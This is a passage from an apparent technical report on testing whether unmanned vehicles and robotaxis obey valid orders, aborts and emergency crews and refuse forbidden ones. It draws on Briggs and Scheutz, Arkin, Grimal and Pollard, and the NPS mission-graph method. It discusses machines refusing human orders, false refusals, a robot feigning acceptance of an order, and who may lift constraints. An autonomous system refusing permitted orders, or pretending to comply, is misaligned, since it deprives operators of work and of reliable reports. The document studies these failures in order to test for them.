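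The Department also recommends that safety-significant commands require at least two independent messages in the right order. This is a good precaution against firing a weapon by accident, but it could make an abort less reliable. If the radio loses one message in ten at random, a single-message abort gets through 90 per cent of the time and a two-message abort only 81 per cent.

A vehicle can reach its preset safe state and still be unsafe. In one of the Department's examples, an unmanned craft detected that its steering cable had snapped, moved to its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The craft had complied with DSP-11, but the Department suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been better. Testers should measure how long the boat takes to reach its safe state, then keep watching, perhaps for an hour, to see whether it stays safe.

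### Lost link

The Department recommends that a vehicle enter a safe state when it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time. The vehicle should also be able to distinguish a planned loss from an unexpected one. Suppose the limit is 30 seconds and the patrol boat loses contact for 40 seconds whenever it passes behind a headland. Unless the mission order lists that gap as planned, the boat will abandon its patrol on every lap.

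After the time runs out, the boat can continue, hold its position, return or shut down. Any of these can be the wrong choice.

A boat that loses contact briefly can continue on its own, but nobody can recall it during that time if circumstances change. The Department gives the example of a drone that flies out of range because nobody programmed a return point.

Holding position makes the boat easy to find, but is dangerous in a busy shipping lane or if the protected ship is heading towards the boat.

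Returning home is often the natural choice, but the straight line home may cross the 500 m zone, or the boat may not have enough fuel. The Department advises planners to set alternative recovery points with the remaining fuel in mind. An opponent who knows that the boat returns when jammed can also send it home without forging an order.

Shutting down can stop a runaway engine, but the boat then drifts. If the boat is 650 m from the protected ship, a current of 0.5 m per second towards the ship would carry the boat into the zone in five minutes.

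A planner could combine the options. The boat might continue for 30 seconds, then return by a route that its own radar shows is clear of the zone. If there were no such route, it would hold its position, and it would shut down only if its steering or engine control failed. The test must also cover what happens when the link comes back, because old orders may arrive all at once. In another of the Department's examples, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. When communication returns, the drone and its weapons should default to the planned state.

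### Criteria for recalling the patrol boat

The numbers in this table are illustrative. A real programme would derive them from its own boat, radio and surroundings.

| Criterion | Quantity | Threshold | Log entry that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts valid recalls | Share of valid recalls sent that the boat accepts | At least 99 of 100 | Sender's log and boat's log, matched by order number |
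| Acknowledges | Time from receipt to a reply of "accepted" or "rejected", with the reason | At most 2 s | Times of receipt and reply |
| Acts in time | Time from sending to the start of the turn | At most 5 s in every run | Time sent, rudder angle and heading |
| Rejects forgeries | Share of unauthenticated recalls rejected | All | Failed signature check and unchanged course |
| Rejects replays | Share of recalls with a used number that cause no new action | All | Order number and date of first use |
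| Has one controller | Time with no control entity or more than one | 0 s | Boat's control record, with handover numbers |
| Aborts | Time from sending an abort to the safe state, with navigation software frozen | At most 5 s | Separate recorder on the engine and rudder |
| Handles lost link | Time from last contact to the start of the fallback | 30 to 35 s | Time of last message and fallback chosen |
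| Gets home lawfully | Smallest distance from the protected ship | At least 500 m | Position tracks of both vessels |

The first row needs the sender's log because the boat can't record an order it never received. The lost-link row has a lower limit as well as an upper one because a boat that gives up after five seconds also fails to follow its orders.

### Orders from police and emergency crews

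A police officer at a crossroads cannot sign an order with a private key, so a driverless taxi has to recognise that the person waving is an officer, work out what the gesture means and follow it, even if the traffic light shows something else. Testers need to measure the share of officers' signals that the taxi obeys and the share of other people's gestures that it wrongly obeys. Wrongly obeying a gesture is equivalent to accepting a forged order. Stopping for a prankster does little harm, but driving through a red light for one could kill somebody, so the taxi should need stronger evidence before obeying a signal to do so.

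A siren is also a command to the taxi. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described fire engines ending up nose to nose with Waymo taxis. He said the taxi recognises the siren but then stops. That taxi would pass a test that checked only whether it detected the siren and stopped. A better test would measure the time until the fire engine has room to get past.

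For spoken orders, California relies on company staff. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules in April 2026. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies that run lighter driverless vehicles must certify from 1 July that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. An official near the vehicle must be able to reach them as quickly through a two-way voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it or make it move as directed. These provisions set no time limit for moving the vehicle, so a tester would have to add one, such as 60 seconds from the official's request to the first movement.

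An emergency geofencing message is an electronic order for vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message. The area stays closed for as long as the official specifies.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and there is no separate deadline for the last taxi to leave. An earlier California DMV draft defined the area as one where driverless vehicles could not operate until the agency let travel resume. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft went beyond state law, and the DMV agreed and changed the definition. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sounds stricter. It states that vehicles already inside "must exit" and no others may enter,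 and that a company whose vehicles break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended.

A taxi travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in two minutes, so it could enter an area 500 m across and drive past the fire before the company had to send an instruction. Testers should therefore record when the official sent the message, when the company sent its instruction, when the last taxi left and how many entered in the meantime.

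Testers should also try false messages. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a geofencing message as one sent by "commonly available communication methods", and the message can identify the place by a street address or intersection. This is practical for a fire crew in a hurry, but the definition doesn't require a signature or any other proof of who sent the message. Companies must separately certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands.

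There appear to be no published figures on how often companies meet the 30-second or two-minute limits. Elias said his department had collected 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles over several years, but a compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how often such vehicles met emergency crews. He also said that the QR codes firefighters can scan to report a blocking taxi work only some of the time. Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that city officials have also used planned closures, keeping Waymo taxis off much of the San Francisco waterfront for Fleet Week. Compliance with a closure announced days ahead is weak evidence of how a fleet would respond to a fire.

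Some data should come from the reports that companies testing without a driver must now file when a vehicle gets stuck. Companies must report how many minutes the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but they don't have to report how long it took to leave a geofenced area. From 2028, local authorities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 on companies whose vehicles obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Thirty minutes is too long to use as a test threshold, since a fire crew needs the road clear much sooner.

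## Criteria for refusing forbidden actions

Suppose the watch officer orders the patrol boat to inspect a vessel 300 m from the protected ship. The order passes every validity check, but the boat must refuse it because the inspection would take the boat inside the 500 m zone.

### Four things people call refusal

People also say that a vehicle "refuses" when it lacks the fuel for a task or is waiting for permission. Each case needs its own criterion. The numbers below are illustrative.

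| What the boat does | Trigger | Required response | Report to the operator | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a task beyond its ability | The order needs more fuel, speed or equipment than the boat has | Keeps to its current task | "Unable", and what is missing | Declines at least 99 of 100 impossible orders before setting off |
| Waits for a person | The mission order requires confirmation of this step | Holds position outside the limit | A question, with the data needed to answer it | Never starts the step without a "yes" from the control entity |
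| Stops midway | The boat is about to break a constraint | Turns away and goes to a safe state | "Stopped", with the constraint and the distance | Stays outside 500 m in every run |
| Rejects a valid order | Every way of carrying it out would break a constraint | Does not start | "Forbidden", with the constraint and the distances | Carries out at most 1 of 1,000 forbidden orders and refuses at most 20 of 1,000 permitted ones |

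Only stopping midway and rejecting a valid order are refusals in the strict sense. The vehicle's report has to distinguish the four cases because the officer will act on it. If a boat refuses a forbidden action but reports "unable: low fuel", the officer may send a second boat with a full tank to do the same thing.

Testers can check the boat's stated reason for refusing by sending the same order twice and changing only the fact that should matter. If the boat refuses to inspect a vessel 300 m from the protected ship, it should accept the order when the vessel is 800 m away, and if it refuses because its tank is nearly empty, it should accept with a full one. This also distinguishes a refusal from a fault such as a dead engine, which would keep the boat from moving in both trials.

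A boat waiting for confirmation must not treat silence as a yes. The mission order should specify how long the boat waits, perhaps two minutes, and what it does next if nobody answers.

Stopping an action midway requires an early trigger. If the boat needs 50 m to turn away and its distance reading could be wrong by 20 m, it has to start turning 570 m from the ship. If the ship is also approaching at 8 m per second and the turn takes five seconds, the trigger distance increases to 610 m.

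### The Briggs and Scheutz conditions

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive, their word for an order:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it, both normally and at this moment.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** it is able to do it right now.
4. **Social role and obligation:** its role obliges it to do this for this person.
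5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it violates no norm.

A patrol boat may be unable to carry out an order because it has no procedure for taking water samples (knowledge), its camera is broken (capacity), or it is in the middle of a rescue (timing). An order from the watch officer after the noon handover fails on role because the officer no longer has the authority to give it. Of these examples, only the order to enter the 500 m zone fails on permissibility, because the action itself is forbidden.

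The software first checks whether a sentence is a directive, then whether the robot has a script for the task. Next it checks role and permissibility. Roughly, the robot adopts a goal if it is obligated to achieve it and nothing permits it not to. A supervisor can set ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set certain others. If the goal passes, the robot tries it, and the software checks whether the attempt failed. The wording of the refusal depends on which check stopped the order.

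They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it replied that there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the order, it replied that this was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you" and gave the order again, and the robot walked.

The two refusals came from different parts of the software. The first time, the robot accepted the goal before its sonar detected the drop. The second time, it had already recorded the drop and never adopted the goal. Sending the order once would have tested only one of the two mechanisms.

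The published rules have two weaknesses for a vehicle with real prohibitions. They permit the robot not to act when there is danger, but they don't oblige it to refrain. A spoken promise to catch the robot was also enough to remove the danger, although the rules don't require the robot to check that anyone is in a position to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept and say that systematic evaluations are still needed, so there is no error rate to compare a vehicle with.

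*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Nothing in the order was forbidden, so software that screens only the words of orders would allow it. The constraints therefore have to apply to the robot's planned actions as well.

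The same paper describes an experiment in which people told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. When they chose the red tower, which the robot had just finished building, it protested and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it knocked the tower down. The researchers had programmed it that way to study how people respond to protest, but a vehicle that gave in to repeated orders would carry out a forbidden action. Testers should therefore repeat each forbidden order, perhaps ten times and in different words, and fail the vehicle if it obeys even once.

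Briggs and colleagues also cite evidence that a robot should reject an improper order clearly, because merely asking for clarification can have a bad influence on the person who gave the order and on bystanders. They warn against pretending to accept an order, since people who discover the pretense may stop trusting the robot. If the patrol boat answers a forbidden order with "accepted" and then doesn't move, it should fail the test, even though it stayed outside the zone.

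### Trading violations against false refusals

Before the patrol boat sets off, its software predicts how close an order would bring the boat to the protected ship, and refuses the order if the predicted distance is below a threshold. Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 m, so about two thirds of predictions are within 50 m of the true distance. A tester sends forbidden orders that would actually bring the boat to 450 m from the ship, and permitted orders that would keep it 600 m away.

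The last three columns of the table estimate the total harm from 1,000 such orders, 10 of them forbidden. The unit is the harm done by one false refusal, and each column makes a different assumption about how much worse a violation is.

| Refuse if prediction is below | Forbidden orders carried out, per 1,000 | Permitted orders refused, per 1,000 | Harm if a violation is 10 times worse | 100 times worse | 1,000 times worse |
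|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 159 | 23 | **38** | 181 | 1,609 |
| 525 m | 67 | 67 | 73 | **133** | 734 |
| 550 m | 23 | 159 | 159 | 180 | **385** |
| 600 m | 1 | 500 | 495 | 496 | 508 |

A threshold of 500 m matches the rule but lets through almost one forbidden order in six. Raising it reduces violations but increases false refusals. The best of these four thresholds is 500 m, 525 m or 550 m, depending on how bad a violation is.

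Somebody therefore has to estimate the harm from violations and false refusals before setting acceptable rates for each. If the protected ship is carrying explosives, a violation could easily be 1,000 times worse than a missed inspection. But if the order is to pick up a drowning sailor, a false refusal could let the sailor die, while a brief entry into the zone might do no damage. A single threshold for the whole vehicle can't suit both tasks, so the criteria should set one for each constraint and type of task.

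Better sensors improve both rates at once. With a standard deviation of 25 m and a threshold of 525 m, the boat would carry out about 1 in 1,000 forbidden orders and refuse about 1 in 1,000 permitted ones. Meeting the earlier criterion for rejecting valid orders requires a standard deviation below about 29 m, so a boat with a standard deviation of 50 m could not meet it at any threshold.

The rates also depend on which orders the tester chooses. If the forbidden orders had taken the boat to 300 m instead of 450 m, the boat would have refused almost all of them, even with the 500 m threshold. The criteria should fix these distances in advance so that a manufacturer can't pass by testing only easy cases.

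Forbidden orders are rare, so false refusals can outnumber correct ones. With a threshold of 525 m, the boat would refuse about 75 of the 1,000 orders in the example, and 66 of those refusals would be false. A watch officer who sees that nearly nine in ten refusals are false will start to look for ways to bypass them.

### Who may lift a constraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described to *Communications of the ACM* two kinds of override for armed robots. A negative override lets the operator stop the robot from shooting. A positive override is for when the robot reports that it can't engage a target and the operator insists that it can. Both belong to a component called the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype of this component.

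The two overrides need different safeguards. Stopping is usually the less harmful mistake, so several people can have the red button. A positive override removes a protection just when the software has detected a problem, so fewer people should have it, and they should have to record each use.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) gives each constraint at least three data fields: its logical form, plain-text descriptions, and a flag that shows whether it is active. Anyone who can change that flag can lift the constraint. A patrol boat's constraints therefore also need fields that specify who may lift them, how far and for how long.

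A sensible starting point is to let people lift limits they had the authority to set. A commander who chose a 500 m distance as a precaution can reduce it, but can't waive a distance set by law.

| Constraint | Who may lift it | Limits | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before approaching a crewed vessel | Watch officer | One approach | Officer, time and order number |
| Stay in harbour if waves exceed 1.5 m | Mission commander | One hour, up to 2 m | The above, plus the forecast and reason |
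| Stay 500 m from the protected ship, if the commander set the distance | Commander, with a second officer's agreement | One task, no closer than 400 m | The above, plus both signatures and the boat's warning |
| Stay 500 m from the protected ship, if the law set the distance | Nobody | None | Every request |
| Never ram another vessel | Nobody | None | Every request |

Turning into the zone to avoid a tanker is not an override, because the ranking of rules already covers it and no person has to intervene.

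A tester should try to lift each constraint in the table with the wrong person's key, then try the last two with the commander's key. Every attempt must fail. The tester should also use the commander's key to lift the 500 m distance limit, let the permission expire while the boat is out of radio contact, and check that the limit returns. Nothing else should change in the meantime. For example, if lowering the distance to 400 m also switches off the wave limit, the override has failed.

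A constraint that nobody may lift can still make the boat refuse a legitimate command when its information is wrong. Suppose the software mistakes a moored ferry for the protected ship and refuses to bring the boat home because the ferry is beside the boat's berth. The officer needs a way to correct the ship's position without changing the rule. But an officer who wanted to break the rule could use the same correction to enter a false position, much as a false "I will catch you" would have fooled the robot at the edge. The boat should log who made each correction and accept it only if a second source, such as the ship's own position broadcast, confirms it.

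### Should a machine refuse a human order?

The dispute matters most for vehicles that can kill and for orders that no written constraint covers. Suppose an armed version of the patrol boat receives a genuine order to fire on a vessel whose crew are waving a white flag, and the mission order includes nothing about surrender.

In the NPS group's approach, the boat would fire unless another constraint stopped it. Brutzman and colleagues regard a robot as an inanimate object that can't bear moral responsibility, so qualified people must make moral and legal judgements and answer for the results, including unforeseen ones. The designer builds a machine that checks the constraints people wrote and switches to a planned alternative when it is about to break one. The tester checks what happens when each task succeeds, fails or is about to break a constraint. This is by far the easiest of the approaches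 to test, but it protects only against violations of the listed constraints.

Arkin would put the law of war into the machine permanently, so a ban on attacking people who surrender would apply whether or not the commander remembered it. In his account, autonomy is only the delegation of decisions to a machine that a human has programmed, so a refusal requires no free will. He argues more broadly that such machines could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. If he is right, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths. Testing his claim would require comparing the machine's results with records of how soldiers behave in the same situations.

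Arkin's more recent work with Wagner and colleagues suggests what the tests might look like. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes simulating many variants of one mission. In its example, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy in an area where it has permission to attack. There is a hospital close by to the west, an apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The drone receives a readiness level, with 0 for an illegal use, 1 for minimal legal compliance as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers for improvements on that baseline. Optional letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians.

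The final level combines how hard the mission is, what the drone's design and test documents show it can do, and how it behaves in simulation. Only the behaviour can change from run to run. Depending on how the formula weights these parts, strong design and test documents might offset bad behaviour in simulation, so a tester should report the number of unlawful attacks separately. The method is still under development, and the paper gives no results for a real weapon.

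The lawyers Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, want a machine that examines the order itself. Under the Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit harm to civilians. Grimal and Pollard argue that once machines can help with this, armed forces that have them will sometimes be legally required to use them. They add that a soldier who disobeys risks a court martial, whereas a machine can refuse without fear for its job or life.

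The proposed check has several stages. The machine authenticates the order, then assesses whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It then checks the order against other treaties and the rules of engagement. If the order fails a stage, the machine can respond in three ways. In "passive refusal" it informs the sender of the problem and allows a similar order. In "active refusal" it rejects the order but will still consider similar ones. In "preventative refusal" it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

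Grimal and Pollard distinguish three tracks for deciding when to refuse an order. On the one closest to US practice, soldiers refuse only orders that they know, or should know, are manifestly unlawful. A middle track requires refusal of any order that breaches the customs of war or applicable treaties. The track closest to German practice also considers human dignity, the chance of success and national policy. Refusing a lawful but pointless order could therefore be wrong in one navy and right in another, so testers have to specify which track the test oracle uses. Grimal and Pollard would combine parts of all three tracks but would not test human dignity separately, partly because they see no way to quantify it.

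Some of Grimal and Pollard's checks are fairly concrete. They suggest that such a system aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988 might have picked up the identification signal from Iran Air Flight 655 and stopped the missile that destroyed the airliner. A tester could simulate that case with and without the signal. Other checks are much less concrete. The machine is supposed to notice when an order comes from revenge or fear, but it is hard to see how anyone could set an error rate for detecting such motives. Grimal and Pollard also assume future machines so capable that they would count, at first sight, as conscious.

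Even they become cautious when the stakes are highest, recommending passive refusal of an order to launch nuclear weapons, which leaves the decision with humans. Their disagreement with the NPS group is therefore smaller than it first appears, since a machine that warns and waits leaves the judgment to a person. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that respects the chain of command, defined as authority exercised for "a lawful objective", but does not specify what a machine should do if it calculates that the objective is unlawful.

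In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The more autonomous the aircraft, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Even a perfect test record would not answer this objection, because it concerns who is responsible for a killing, not how often the machine errs.

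But Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. It concerns systems that act on their own reasons and learn from experience, in ways that their makers can't predict. He says that "fire and forget" weapons, which only guide themselves to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A boat that follows fixed constraints is much closer to these weapons than to the systems he has in mind. He also accepts that human approval of each lethal decision avoids the problem for now, though he expects the speed of battle to push people out of that role.

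Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a blank cheque. That would formally name someone as responsible, but it is less clear that punishing them for something they could neither foresee nor stop would be just, which was Sparrow's original point. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would ban weapons that operate without human supervision but might accept, under strict conditions, some that a person watches and can stop.

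A designer who takes Sparrow seriously would build a weapon that can't fire until a named person approves the target. The tester would check that it never fires without approval, and that the person actually judges each target before approving it. To check the second, the tester could include targets that the person ought to reject, such as the crew with the white flag, and count how many the person approves. An operator who has two seconds for each decision and approves nearly every target is exercising very little judgement, even though their name is in the log.

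## Checking mission orders before launch

A planner can catch some forbidden orders before the patrol boat leaves harbour. If the mission order sends the boat to inspect a vessel 300 m from the protected ship, the planner can see the problem on a chart. Gaps are harder to spot. For example, an order might require the boat to approach and photograph a vessel, but not specify what to do if the vessel drifts into the 500 m zone. The NPS group's method is meant to find such gaps by restricting what a mission order can contain.

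### Three outcomes

In this method, a mission is a graph of phases, such as "search" or "return to base". The vehicle carries out one phase at a time, and each phase ends in success, failure or exception. The mission order specifies which phase follows each outcome. In a 2020 example from Brutzman and colleagues, a successful launch leads to the next phase, a failed launch leads to troubleshooting, and an exception leads to waiting for instructions.

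The group added a third outcome, "exception", for cases where the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. Without it, a patrol boat that couldn't find the vessel and one that couldn't reach it without entering the forbidden zone would both report failure and do the same thing next. The added outcome lets the first boat search elsewhere while the second leaves the area.

The third outcome has since been broadened. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) also use it when a phase runs out of time or the vehicle can't determine whether the phase succeeded. A log that shows only "exception" therefore doesn't prove that the vehicle refused anything.

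If a planner leaves out a phase's failure branch, the default rules in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) have the vehicle do whatever it would have done after success. This is convenient for a phase like "send a position report", because the mission should usually go on even if the report doesn't get through. But it is dangerous for "check that the protected ship is more than 500 m away", because the vehicle would proceed even if the check failed. Planners should have to write all three branches for any phase that checks a constraint.

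### From written order to simulation

The planner writes the graph in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which both people and software can read. AVCL has a fixed set of 12 task types, which the group drew from several earlier systems. This lets very different vehicles use the same orders, but some tasks don't fit the types well. For instance, Brutzman and colleagues found it awkward to describe scanning for ships as "SampleEnvironment".

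Software first checks the syntax, including whether every number is within its permitted range. A conversion program then breaks the order into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. For the patrol boat, these might include:

- Inspection mission / starts with / Launch
- Approach / on exception goes to / Withdraw
- 500 m limit / applies to / Approach

The next check uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules for how they can relate. For example, a mission starts with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to every goal in it. Reasoning software applies the rules and looks for contradictions. If the order gives the boat a task that the boat's description rules out, the software can report this before launch.

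This software doesn't treat a missing statement as false. If nobody wrote a distance limit for the approach, the software treats the limit as unknown and finds no contradiction. The planner therefore also needs queries to check that the required statements are present.

The Naval Postgraduate School has published three such queries for its missions. They list the phases and their branches, find the first phase, and find any phase that can lead back to itself. None of them checks that the necessary ethical constraints are present, which the group leaves to future queries. That is a serious gap, because a forgotten prohibition is one of the mistakes a commander would most want to find.

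The last step is to run the order in a simulator called the AUV Workbench, which models how the vehicle moves through the water. If the order fails at any step, the planner corrects it and starts again. Each step finds different mistakes:

| Step | A mistake it can find | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | A minimum distance of "5oo m", with letters for zeros | 50 m instead of 500 m |
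| Ontology | Two first phases that the order declares to be different | No distance limit at all |
| Queries | An approach with no distance limit, if somebody writes that query | A limit around the wrong ship |
| Simulation | A turn so wide that it takes the boat into the zone | A current stronger than the simulated one |

### The Sailor Overboard mission

In the group's simplest mission, an unmanned aircraft or boat helps a ship's crew rescue someone who has fallen into the sea. The eight phases below come from Brutzman and McGhee, but the branches are illustrative.

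| Phase | Task | Next phase after success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Leave the ship | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Rendezvous | Go straight to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Search | Find the sailor and mark the position | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Track | Watch the sailor until safe, without hindering the rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Return | Go to the recovery point | 6 | 7 | 8 |
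| 6. Final success | Halt and prepare for recovery | End | End | End |
| 7. Final failure | Halt and switch on a recovery beacon | End | End | End |
| 8. Final exception | Halt and await further orders | End | End | End |

Suppose the vehicle is a small drone. It launches successfully (phase 1), but the sailor has drifted from the last known position, so the rendezvous fails (phase 2). The drone searches and finds the sailor (phase 3). It then hovers overhead until an exception occurs because it is about to get in the way of an approaching rescue helicopter (phase 4). The drone flies to the recovery point (phase 5), then halts and waits for the crew to collect it (phase 6).

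If the drone had failed to launch, it would have gone straight to phase 7. If a constraint had stopped it on the way back, it would have ended in phase 8. The commander can also take manual control or order the drone to stand off, because this mission happens close to the ship.

The graph looks the same for every vehicle, but the planner has to define "halt" for each type. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs down, whereas a boat drifts and a fixed-wing aircraft can't halt in the air.

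### Counting every path

The branches in the table give 29 possible sequences of outcomes, which one person can read in an afternoon. Eight phases with three outcomes each would give at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences, but the last three phases end the mission. Only the first five branch, so the maximum is 3⁵ = 243 if no phase repeats. The actual count is lower because many outcomes skip phases or end the mission early.

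Loops make mission orders harder to check. If the drone loses sight of the sailor, it should search again, so the failure branch of phase 4 should lead back to phase 3. The drone could then keep finding and losing the sailor forever, and the number of paths would be infinite. Allowing one repeat gives 53 paths, and each further repeat adds 24. The group's solution is to limit the time or the number of repeats in the software that carries out the phase. In its lifeboat and pirate missions, human controllers can also choose the next task.

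In Brutzman and colleagues' 2012 search-and-sample mission, an underwater vehicle searches Area A, takes a sample, searches Area B, meets a second vehicle and returns to base. The program contained three yes-or-no questions, which would allow eight sequences of answers, but only six could actually occur. Adding ethical constraints raised the number of questions to eight, which would allow 256 sequences, but the group found only 19. They examined all 19 and agreed that the constraints were correctly in place.

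One of the printed sequences contradicts the written constraint, which sends the vehicle to the meeting point if it can't search Area A ethically. In that run, a person answers that an ethical search is not possible, and the vehicle then searches Area B. The count of sequences has the same error. The printed program follows the constraint and allows 18 sequences, whereas a program that goes to Area B allows 19. The run may have come from an older version of the program, but the researchers still looked at every path and missed the error in the first one.

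Exhaustive checking is therefore only as reliable as the person or program that compares each path with the rule. Software is better suited to this than a tired reader. It could search all 19 sequences for any in which "unethical" in Area A leads to something other than the meeting point, though someone would still have to specify which endings are wrong. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program for the group in December 2020 that runs through the variations of an AVCL mission and detects loops.

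In the 2012 test, a person also typed in whether ethical execution was possible each time the program prompted for an answer. The test covered what the vehicle does after a "no", but not whether a vehicle could determine the answer itself.

### Why the group gave up predicate logic

Phoenix, the group's first underwater vehicle, had top-level software that held rules and facts in predicate logic instead of using such a graph. Predicate logic can express general statements such as "every vehicle that is low on power must surface". The software tried to prove that the mission's goals could be achieved, and the vehicle's actions were a by-product of that proof.

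No procedure can determine, for every set of rules in predicate logic, whether a given conclusion follows. A planner might still prove that one mission is correct, but can't count on getting an answer for the next. Contradictory rules are worse, because they make the vehicle's behaviour unpredictable. A vehicle with a finite graph looks up the next phase instead of having to prove anything, and a planner can do the same lookup before launch.

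A vehicle that follows a graph has no good response to a situation for which nobody wrote a branch, and can only fall back on a general exception. The graph also shifts much of the difficulty into the phases. "Search Area A" is a single box in the graph, but the software inside it may have to find its way around unknown obstacles, and nobody can test that on every possible seabed. A time limit helps when a search gets stuck, because the search then counts as a failure and the graph has a branch for it, but it doesn't help if the software wrongly reports success.

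### Four scenarios and four levels

Brutzman and colleagues wrote missions for four increasingly difficult scenarios and used them to derive four levels at which a navy might qualify a vehicle.

| Level | The vehicle may | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Help to save lives close to its commander | Find a sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Help to save lives far from its commander | Find and follow a drifting lifeboat |
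| 3. Advanced | Save lives or use lethal force over long periods, with restraint | Defend a merchant ship from pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where an enemy is using deception | Respond to a false warship signal from a hospital ship |

The lifeboat mission adds distance and unreliable communications. If fuel runs low, the vehicle may stay with the lifeboat, for example by landing on it or drifting nearby, and leave a beacon. In the pirate mission, the vehicle photographs the boats around the merchant ship and a person confirms which are hostile. It then issues warnings, such as loudspeaker messages, sirens and smoke, and may attack only after a person authorises lethal force.

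In the hospital ship mission, an opponent secretly boards the ship in harbour and attaches devices that imitate the signals of an attacking warship. A swarm of armed robots is guarding the area. Brutzman and McGhee compare two orders for the swarm. Under the first, the robots move towards a signal above a set strength and attack, damaging or sinking the hospital ship. Brutzman and McGhee call this a war crime.

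The second order starts the same way but adds two steps before any attack. The robots classify the target as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. In the scenario, the person does not authorise it, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

The first order is well formed, since its steps follow each other logically and the mission ends. The group ran its three published queries on both orders, but none checks whether a person has to confirm an attack. A planner could add a query that looks for any path from launch to an attack without a confirmation in between. It would reject the first order and accept the second. The method can therefore catch this mistake, but only if somebody has already thought of the rule.

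The second order also depends on accurate information. If the robots classify the hospital ship as a foe and the person believes them, the robots will still attack it. They could also mistake a foe for a harmless vessel. Brutzman and colleagues mention the 2000 attack on the USS Cole, in which suicide bombers disguised a small boat full of explosives. If robots classified such a boat as neutral, the additional steps could delay the defence. The group argues that its constraints speed up the defence, but gives no timings to support this.

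The four levels are a sensible order for introducing vehicles, but they aren't yet a test because they don't specify pass marks, numbers of runs or acceptable error rates. They also tie deception to lethal force, so the unarmed patrol boat doesn't clearly fit any level. Level 2 seems sufficient because the boat uses no weapons, but a false position broadcast from the protected ship could lead the boat into the zone. A buyer would do better to specify distance, force and deception separately.

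### When an operator can take responsibility

The NPS group argues that a person can fairly be held responsible for what the vehicle does only if that person could foresee the result, and it sets three conditions for the mission order.

**Semantic correctness** means that the operator understands the order and can follow how it moves from one phase to the next in all foreseeable circumstances. The watch officer should be able to explain what happens after each outcome of any phase of the patrol boat's mission. This limits the size of the graph, because an officer who signs an order with a million paths hasn't understood it in this sense, even if software can check them all.

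**Consistent clarity** means that the order keeps its meaning between approval and execution. If the officer approves a 500 m limit and a conversion program passes the number 500 to a boat that measures in yards, the boat would keep only 457 m away. This method carries that risk because the group converts AVCL orders into several other programming languages for use in many kinds of vehicle. One safeguard is to run every sequence of outcomes through both the original and the converted order and compare the results. That would catch a changed branch but not a changed unit, so somebody also has to compare the numbers and units.

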